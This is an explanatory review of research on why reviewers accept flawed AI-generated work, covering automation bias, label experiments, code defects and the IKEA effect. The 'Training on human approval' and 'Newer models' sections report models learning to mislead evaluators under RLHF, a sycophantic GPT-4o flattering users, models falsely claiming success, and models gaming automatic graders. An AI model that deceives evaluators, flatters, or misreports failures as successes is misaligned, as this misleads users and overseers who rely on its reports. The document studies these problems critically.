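### Less anger at machines

People seem to get less angry at an algorithm than at a person for the same discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its hiring process gave them lower scores. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had assigned the scores, others that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73.4 at the specialist's actions and 61.1 at the algorithm's.

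The researchers first ran this experiment with 240 people, found no significant difference, and then increased the sample to about 800. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but the difference remains significant after a statistical correction for this. Five further experiments on discrimination by race, age or gender also found less outrage at algorithms. The largest, with 1,503 people in the UK, found the smallest effect, 0.26 standard deviations.

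Participants were less outraged by the algorithm mainly because they saw less prejudice behind what it did. Motive matters a great deal in judging discrimination but much less in judging a software bug. If a colleague's code charges customers twice, a reviewer is unlikely to think the colleague intended it, but might suspect carelessness. The reviewer may find it odd to accuse a model of carelessness.

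In eight experiments, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021, *When Algorithms Fail*) found that consumers respond less negatively to a brand's harmful error if an algorithm made it than if a person did. Consumers see the algorithm as having less of a mind, so they hold it less responsible. They are less forgiving when the algorithm seems human, uses machine learning, or does a subjective or interactive task. A chatbot that writes code uses machine learning, is interactive and often seems human, so these results imply that consumers would forgive it less than they would a simpler program.

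Using an algorithm does not always protect the company from anger, either. In another experiment by Bigman and colleagues, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened job applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person (23.6 against 11.4). News of discrimination raised their anger less when the company used an algorithm, so anger at the two companies ended up about equal.

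### Trust, blame and praise

After a machine makes an error, people can trust its future output less without thinking the machine was at fault. One woman in the mammography interviews said that hospitals must have technology people can trust, but also that "we can't blame the technology." In her view, the physician is always accountable.

Bigman and colleagues measured something close to both reactions in 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. These employees were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had (6.16 against 6.60 on a seven-point scale). But their support for discarding the algorithm did not differ significantly from their support for firing the person, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The gap in outrage appeared only among employees with at least average self-reported knowledge of AI, so knowing more about AI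 does not seem to make people blame it more.

Reviewers who lose trust in a model after seeing it fail will probably judge its next change less leniently. In signal detection terms, they will set a higher criterion for approving it. A lack of blame could explain why the developer in the opening example sent the model a friendly reply but would have been sharp with a colleague. The developer may think equally badly of the code in both cases but see no point in scolding software.

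It does not explain why the developer called the code great work. If people see no motive behind what a machine does, they have less reason to credit it as well as to blame it. Bigman and colleagues found this with descriptions of companies that hired unusually many women. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated such a company's hiring 50.8 for praise and reward when a person had scored the applicants, and 41.9 when an algorithm had.

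One result comes close to showing leniency about the fault itself. Bigman and colleagues asked 230 people whether the scoring had discriminated against women and treated them differently from men. Average agreement was 89.1 out of 100 for the human specialist and 80.2 for the algorithm, although the scoring was the same. People apparently saw the fault as slightly smaller when a machine committed it. Most of them still saw the fault, however, and the researchers did not ask whether they would have let the scores stand.

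## Trust in automation and mistakes left uncorrected

People can think poorly of a machine's work and still leave its mistakes uncorrected. Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people who do this discount information that contradicts the output. Many experiments show people following wrong advice from AI, but they often lack a comparison group that gets the same advice from a person. In an experiment that included such a group, Greek teachers corrected wrong marks by less when they believed an algorithm, rather than a person, had proposed them, but only when the marks were too low.

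### From a suggestion to an uncorrected mistake

Automation bias starts when a system supplies an answer before the person has worked one out, so the person only has to decide whether it is acceptable. Some people may miss mistakes because they check the answer less carefully than they would check their own work. Others do check it but may still leave mistakes uncorrected because they anchor on the answer, meaning they start from it and don't move far enough away.

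Suppose a coding agent writes the payment code from the opening example and adds a note that retrying is safe because the bank ignores repeated requests. According to the bank's documentation, the bank processes every request it receives. A developer writing the code alone would have had to look this up, but one who sees the agent's note accepts it and merges the change.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after examining a case themselves. Software may show its answer first, and the doctor may then look mainly for evidence that fits it. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* describes a similar risk with programs that detect AI-written text. A teacher who sees a result such as "AI content: 87%" may make up their mind before reading the essay closely.

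A wrong suggestion can mislead people even on an easy task. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI recommended the wrong class whenever 60% of the cells were dark. People who saw its recommendations, with no warning that it could be wrong, misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 4% for people who worked without it.

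Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as the developer did with the agent's note, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert. If an AI reviewer lists two badly named variables but misses the double charge, a developer who fixes the variables and checks nothing else has made an error of omission. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, cite research in which radiologists were more likely to miss abnormalities that their detection software had missed.

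Complacency is a related lapse in which people supervising an automated system check it too rarely because it seldom fails. It doesn't require them to be persuaded by any particular answer. A developer who lets an agent merge changes overnight and stops reading the logs is complacent, whereas one who reads a change and believes a false note attached to it shows automation bias.

Algorithm appreciation is different again, because it compares two sources. Logg, Minson and Moore use the term, in a 2019 paper of that name, for a tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, they measured how far people shift their answer toward the advice:

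weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a developer expects a job to take 10 days, hears an algorithm's estimate of 20 and settles on 14, the developer has given the estimate a weight of 0.4. If the same estimate from a colleague would have had a weight of only 0.2, the developer shows algorithm appreciation, which may be sensible if the algorithm makes better estimates. Automation bias doesn't require a comparison between AI and human advice. Someone who accepts every suggestion, whoever makes it, will show automation bias with an AI system without being more lenient toward AI than toward people.

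### When people check less

People have less reason to check automation that has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately created such a record. They gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions from what seemed to be a new AI product, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

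Experience therefore helped, though it did not fully protect anyone. A personal stake in the task may also help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four studies all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine tested Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the automation bias in experiments may occur because participants have no reason to care about the answer and so make little effort.

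In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort of reporting an error. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The extra step made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy did not suffer (68% with the extra step, 66% without it). In signal detection terms, it mainly lowered their criterion for accepting a figure, not their ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with a favorable view of AI let more errors through, but the researchers did not assign those views, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

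In code review, the effort required could make reviewers either less or more likely to correct mistakes in AI-written code than in a colleague's. Fixing generated code by hand takes more work than leaving a comment for a colleague, but typing another prompt does not.

Feedback on past errors matters even when people start out confident. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation argued against correct answers that participants were, on average, 95% sure of. It persuaded 21% of those who had learned the correct answers to earlier questions and 48% of those who had not. Across all conditions, assistants that argued their case in conversation succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a bare statement of the answer.

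### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, and a list stating whether each of the five parts of the answer was correct made the mistake very easy to see. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair, while the others saw an answer with only one correct part, for which 5 was too generous and 2 was fair. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an algorithm. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

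The researchers measured the result with what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the 5 in place has a gap of 3 in both scenarios, and one who raises the harsh mark to 7 has a gap of 1. The teachers were reviewing the marking, so leaving a harsh mark in place is lenient toward whoever proposed it, even though it is hard on the student.

The table shows the average gaps. The adjusted difference takes the teachers' backgrounds into account.

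| Proposed mark of 5 | Gap, colleague | Gap, algorithm | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.200 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the algorithm label. They divided the adjusted difference (0.302 points in the text) by the average gap under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by 0.200 points, or about 14%.

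Both figures come from the same teachers. The adjusted one compares teachers in the same county and subject, and also accounts for age, gender, education, experience and how generously each teacher had marked an earlier exercise. Random assignment can still leave chance differences between groups. If the algorithm group happened to include more teachers who would have come close to the fair mark anyway, the raw difference would understate the label's effect. Adjusting for county and subject alone raises the estimate to 0.264, and adding the other characteristics raises it to 0.300. The method is legitimate, but the 22% is not exact. The confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, which includes the raw difference.

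The interval for generous marks is so wide that the experiment can't rule out an effect of 0.3 points for them too. However, Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two scenarios when they analyze them together.

The label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Even when a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points from the fair one, on average. The algorithm label added 0.2 or 0.3 points. Some of the 1.4 points may reflect disagreement about what the student deserved, and some may be anchoring on the 5, which can happen whoever suggests it.

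The result also depends on separating harsh marks from generous ones, because the simple average of the two adjusted differences is only about 0.1 points. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the experiment in advance. The public part of their plan describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention harsh and generous marks. Another part is not public, so they may have planned the split from the start.

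Monash University headlined its press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omitting the condition about harsh marks. It also emphasized that younger, better educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from AI. The label effect was clearest in those groups, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the comparison because some confidence intervals overlap.

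For the claim about flawed AI work, it matters whether the error is too generous or too harsh. A developer who approves the double-charging payment code rates it too highly, just as the generous mark overrated the student's work, and the label made no reliable difference when the mark was generous. The harsh mark is more like an AI reviewer wrongly rejecting sound code. The experiment suggests that developers might let such a rejection stand more often than one from a colleague.

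### Distrust without correction

After giving their own mark, the teachers rated the colleague or algorithm that had proposed the 5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. They rated the algorithm lower than the colleague in both scenarios, yet left more of its harsh marks uncorrected. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." Reviewers' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will correct its mistakes.

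Goulas and colleagues looked for the reason with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the label into a part that passes through one of the ratings and a remainder. For ability, the part that passes through the rating is

indirect effect = (change in the ability rating due to the label) × (change in the gap per point of ability rating)

For harsh marks, this came to 0.218 points, which the researchers put at 73% of the total effect. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143 points, or 47%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap, which is plausible because teachers who thought well of the grader in one respect usually did so in others.

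The researchers conclude that teachers deferred to the algorithm because they saw it as more competent than a colleague, but this conflicts with the ratings. If the label lowered the ability rating, the first factor in the formula is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second factor is negative too (−1 × −0.2 = 0.2, for example). Teachers who thought less of the grader's ability would then have left larger errors in place, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader seem competent, because the algorithm's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller when it was harsh, but teachers still rated it as less able than a colleague.

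Teachers also rated the grader after marking the exercise, so some who had left the 5 in place may have rated the grader more favorably to justify their decision. The researchers could assign the labels at random, but not teachers' opinions of the grader's ability, and they describe the analysis as suggestive. The experiment gives good evidence that the label changed how teachers treated harsh marks, but it doesn't explain why.

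It may also not predict what teachers do at work. The whole survey took a median of 7.2 minutes, the student was hypothetical, and teachers in a classroom have no list of which parts of an answer are correct. Teachers with real students might check more carefully, or they might be tired and check less.

### The same advice from a person

Wrong advice from AI can have a much larger effect than it did in the teacher experiment. In a pilot study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists scored 15 mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither explaining the suggestions nor showing the radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI significantly reduced their errors.

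However, the pilot study can't show whether the AI label affected these figures, because the researchers told every radiologist that the suggestions came from AI. Suppose they had told another group that the same suggestions came from a senior colleague. If that group had also been correct 28% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, the AI label would have made no difference. If the group had been correct 45% of the time, the AI label would have lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Every radiologist also saw the wrong suggestions on the same mammograms, so if those were harder to score, the advice didn't cause all of the 50-point drop. Beck and colleagues likewise attributed all of their suggestions to AI, so their experiment can't show whether people would have corrected a person's suggestions more often.

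Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, with advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under both labels, and the label had no significant effect. In the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors never gave the right diagnosis.

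The radiologists in this experiment also rated the advice lower in quality when it carried the AI label. Like the Greek teachers, they expressed a lower opinion of AI but were no better at resisting its mistakes. However, the teachers corrected the algorithm's harsh marks less than a colleague's, while the radiologists did about equally badly with both sources.

A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice. Doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. This suggests that an AI label can make people more likely to follow advice, which was the right decision here.

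Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in how people responded to AI and human advice in a military task. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed it 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% in the other group. Neither difference between AI and human advice was statistically significant. The differences between conditions were significant in the full sample of 9,000 adults from which the comparison group came, so that group may have been too small to reveal a slight preference for AI.

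The same paper also leaves human advice out of its measure of automation bias, counting only cases in which people switched to a wrong answer after advice from the AI. This happened in 3.9% of trials for cadets and 9.0% for the comparison group, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias. But cadets changed their answers less often whether the advice came from the AI or a person, so they may just be more stubborn.

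Two more sources report little or no difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave people identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, on tasks that required no expertise. People revised their answers in much the same way under both labels. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people making forecasts gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from a human expert. The confidence intervals (0.42 to 0.79 and 0.37 to 0.71) overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

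A human adviser is a proper control for an AI adviser only if both give the same advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic, but the donations of people who talked to it did not differ from those of people who talked to a person or to nobody. The chatbot also gave more facts and more reasons for its recommendations, so its better ratings may have had little to do with its being an AI.

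Jones and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 has the same limitation. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. GPT-5 was already well ahead in the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record, and much of its advantage probably came from how well it argued.

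## Why faults in generated work are hard to see

A reviewer may approve flawed generated work because it looks careful and its fault is hard to spot. The reviewer could make the same mistake after hearing that a colleague wrote it. In signal detection terms, the reviewer would have a lower d′ (ability to tell flawed work from sound work) for generated work but the same standards for approving it. This could explain why people praise bad code from a model even if they have no bias in favor of AI.

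### Signs of care

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they look for signs that the author was careful. Clear names, full comments, tidy formatting and a confident description take a person time to produce, and someone who spends that time has usually thought about the code as well. A model can produce these in seconds, whether or not the code is right.

Tests written by the model can mislead reviewers in the same way. The payment code assumes a payment failed if the server doesn't respond. If the same model writes the tests, they may check that the code retries the payment but not that it charges the customer only once. The tests then pass because they contain the same mistake as the code.

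Polished writing has become a less reliable sign of quality in other fields. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), readers think more highly of papers with clear but complex language and cite them more often, yet such language often disguises weak science in manuscripts written with the help of language models. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes a similar change in workers' proposals to employers on an online job platform. Before language models became common, workers who wrote stronger proposals put more effort into the job, but among those who used the platform's own AI tool, workers with stronger proposals put in less. Employers who still trust a well-written proposal will make worse choices, whatever they think of AI.

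Extra material can also hide a fault. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined AI answers to questions about research papers. Some wrong answers included background or speculation that obscured the main error and made it harder to check. Others had the right general idea but an incorrect value or term.

### Thinking one understands

Spinellis calls the need to understand code before changing it a control gate, but a reviewer can approve a generated change without that understanding. If the change has already passed its automated tests, nothing reveals that the reviewer has misunderstood it.

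Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, which people often do badly. Spinellis cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability, and concludes that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty generated code. Code that is easy to read may make reviewers more overconfident if they take the ease as a sign of understanding.

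These findings come from other tasks, and the essay does not measure how well code reviewers understand what they approve. The illusion should also affect reviews of a colleague's code, since the reviewer didn't write that either. But the colleague probably had to understand the code to write it, so at least one person has understood it before it is approved.

People can miss an error in a model's answer even when the answer contradicts itself. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning before it intact. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant would approve an answer.

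| Length of answer | Correct answer approved | Wrong answer approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

Participants apparently could not tell right short answers from wrong ones at all. But the experiment included only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so the differences between lengths may come more from the particular questions than from length. All the answers came from a model, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have caught more errors in a person's answers.

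A good argument can make a false answer as convincing as a true one. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 argued against participants' answers to questions they were unsure about. It persuaded 82% of them when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the four experiments, arguments for true answers were more persuasive only when participants had been very confident beforehand. A reviewer who knows the bank's rules well may therefore resist a false explanation of the payment code better than one who is learning the rules from the model.

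### Training on human approval

Training may make models better at producing work that looks right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. The score rewards answers that people would approve of, which are not always correct.

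Suppose a share a of the model's answers is correct, and evaluators approve a share H of the correct answers and F of the wrong ones. Then

approval rate = a × H + (1 − a) × F

Suppose half the answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers (H) and 40% of the wrong ones (F). They then approve 60% of all answers. Raising the share of correct answers to 75% lifts the approval rate to 70%. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that F rises to 60%, also lifts it to 70% without correcting any of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and the model may learn whichever is easier.

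Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens, using two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether a model had produced an output before or after RLHF training.

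| Task and source of the training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All wrong judgments before | All wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' work was hardly any more correct, but evaluators approved it 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. On reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, but faulty ones could still pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from before the training typically failed the first.

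Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem instead of training it directly on human judgments. The result still matters for code review, because a model trained on easy tests may learn to pass the checks a hurried reviewer would run.

The reading results are much less convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not reward correct answers. The model in training saw so little of the passage that it lacked the information to answer in about 86–88% of cases. It could learn to sound persuasive but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer model, training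 raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with general user preferences and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. However, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replies on the same page that the reading setup is realistic because people with little time cannot check a long article either. This is true of some human evaluators, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

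### Newer models and automatic checks

Commercial models have also learned to please people at the expense of accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful." Flattering users is different from hiding a bug, but both can lead people to approve of answers that don't deserve it.

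Developers now train models on many tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic problems or code with tests. This removes the incentive to impress a human judge, but models can still present failures as successes. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models to combine four numbers into a target and rewarded them only for solving the problem. They repeated the training with small random differences, 20 times for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 times for one with 7 billion. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of the smaller model's failures, depending on the run, and 2% to 59% of the larger model's.

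The reward did not depend on whether a model admitted failure, so chance largely determined whether it learned to do so. Two models that solve about the same number of problems may differ greatly in how often they tell the user about a failure. These models are far smaller than the ones most developers use, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial coding agents.

Automatic graders can reward appearance too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning. After one model trained against such a grader, 43% of its gain in score disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers. Much of the gain had therefore come from wording rather than better reasoning.

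### Different kinds of faults

Reviewers may also miss faults in generated code because they are used to the kinds that people make. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with functions written from the same descriptions by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, from April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The researchers looked for faults with static analysis tools, which search code for known problems without running it.

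| Code author | Python, any defect | Java, any defect | Python, security flaw | Java, security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 35.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Neither people nor any one model did consistently better on ordinary defects, but every model produced security flaws in more of its functions than people did. The models' functions also had fewer branches and were much shorter. In Python, the models' averages ranged from 4.5 to 6.9 lines per function, compared with 12.7 for people.

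Human-written Java often had tangled logic, and human-written Python often failed to check for unusual conditions, while the models more often left in unused inputs, debugging messages and passwords written directly into the code. In each model's Python code, the tools found between 7,318 and 13,419 flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human-written Python.

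A reviewer who looks for complicated logic might find a short generated function reassuring, even though one line lets an attacker in. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem when their evaluators searched programs for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. After training, the model made fewer of those mistakes, so evaluators who searched this way caught fewer of its faulty programs.

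Cotroneo and colleagues did not test human reviewers, however, and their results may not apply to current models, which are much more capable. The comparison also gave people an advantage, because the human code came from popular projects, where others may already have corrected it, while the generated functions were first drafts. The tools detect only known patterns, so they could easily miss a fault in the logic, such as charging a customer twice.

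### Recognizing AI work

People usually can't tell whether AI wrote a text unless they are told. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize AI-generated text, images or voices. For application statements, academic manuscripts and essays, average accuracy weighted by the number of evaluators was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

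Two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy program did much better, identifying AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos does not count that study among those clearly above chance, because the calculation treats each evaluator as one observation, however many texts they judged. The review may therefore understate how well some experienced readers can do. Ramos also searched only one database and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 results.

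In three of the studies, evaluators often rated the generated documents higher than the human ones. They weren't told which documents were AI-written, so leniency toward AI can't explain their ratings. Good writing may have impressed them, as it would have in a person's work. But the generated documents may also have deserved the higher ratings, since a personal statement has no deliberately planted fault for the evaluator to miss.

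Ramos concludes that evaluators should stop treating polished writing as evidence of an applicant's ability and look at the facts in the statement instead. Unlike these evaluators, code reviewers often know that a model wrote the code. Knowing this could make them more lenient, or it could make them distrust the polish.

### The same fault under both labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) changed the labels on comments on news articles but kept the text the same. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The 505 participants read a short introduction to fallacies and then rated how logical 32 comments were on a five-point scale. Each participant saw the same label (one of four) on every comment, or no label.

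| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People were more lenient toward faulty reasoning when they thought a person had written it, which is the opposite of the claim that people go easier on AI. The label effect for fallacious comments was 2.53 − 3.35 = −0.82. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so participants were forgiving the fault and not just favoring human work in general.

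The AI label changed ratings little compared with no label, while the human label raised them by almost a point. This fits Zhang and Gosline's idea that people favor humans more than they dislike AI. Participants who saw either label that put the human first also spent about three minutes less on the task, so they may have checked the reasoning less closely.

The experiment shows that labels can change how people judge a fault. It does not show how much polish matters, because Nahar and colleagues did not vary how polished the comments were. Researchers could test this with code by writing a polished and a plain version of the payment code, both with the double charge, and showing each version under both the AI and human labels. If polish misleads reviewers regardless of the author, they will approve the polished version more often than the plain one under either label. If they are lenient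 toward AI, they will approve both versions more often under the AI label. If they discount polish in AI work because they know models produce it easily, the polished version will gain less under the AI label than under the human one.

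## Users' own stake, low expectations and the belief that AI is inevitable

People may also see a fault in a model's work and accept it anyway. They may be attached to work they asked for, pleased that it is better than they expected, or convinced that AI and its faults are here to stay. The evidence is strongest for attachment, because people overrate what they make with AI. The evidence on low expectations is mixed, and the idea that people accept faults because AI seems inevitable is still conjecture.

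### Judging work one asked for

The developer who asks a model for the payment code may spend an hour refining the prompt. Rejecting the result means admitting that the hour was wasted and then spending more time. When a colleague's pull request is bad, the colleague usually has to fix it. The developer therefore has reason to go easier on the model's code, having put work into it and being the one who would have to fix it.

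People will often pay more for something they put effort into than for a ready-made product, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, found this effect in a randomized trial with text that people produced using ChatGPT. Participants who had helped make the text preferred it and would have paid more for it. They were also more satisfied with ChatGPT, so their own effort seems to have improved their opinion of the tool. Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, found that their 174 participants valued AI-generated images more when making them had taken more human effort.

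Preferring one's own text is not always a bias, because someone who steers a model toward a tone they like gets a text that suits them better than one written for nobody in particular. Nemeth and Czuprak also acknowledge that earlier studies of text generation did not find the effect.

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) compared people's ratings of their own pictures with other people's ratings of the same pictures. In an online contest for art made with the image model DALL-E 3, entrants took about six minutes on average to make and choose a picture, and the ten highest-rated pictures earned their makers $25 each. About 13 other people rated each of 95 pictures on a scale from 0 to 10. The makers rated their own pictures 1.99 points higher than non-entrants did and 1.74 points higher than other entrants did.

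The prize gave entrants a reason to inflate their own scores and mark down their rivals. But they rated other people's pictures no lower than non-entrants did, so cheating probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Taste may explain some of it, because entrants could make as many pictures as they wanted and submit the one they liked best.

Every picture in the contest came from AI, so the experiment can't show whether people overrate AI-assisted work more than work they do by hand. Lima and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overvalued creative work they had made without AI. A manager who gave a colleague detailed instructions might judge the result just as leniently. Even if this bias isn't specific to AI, it would favor AI in everyday comparisons, because people have usually requested only the model's work.

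### Whose code it is

Several experiments suggest that people mostly don't feel they own a model's work, which is evidence against the idea that they go easy on it because it feels like their own. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students three short C programming problems. Some could use ChatGPT, and others could only search the web. Among the 55 students in the analysis, those with ChatGPT considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those without it.

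The students with ChatGPT also scored higher on the problems (89% against 69%), so they had good reason to be satisfied with the code. But they remembered less about the problems and their solutions, scoring 41% on a recall test right after the task, compared with 53% for the other group. The gap was about the same two days later. Users who remember little about how the code works will find it hard to criticize, even if they want to be strict.

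In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI assistance lowered writers' sense of ownership whether it came as generic suggestions or as coaching from an AI persona. Personalizing the assistance restored at most about half of the lost ownership. Effort put into the prompt also seems to matter. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. A developer who has rewritten a prompt ten times may therefore be more attached to the code than one who typed a single line, though the study did not test this with code.

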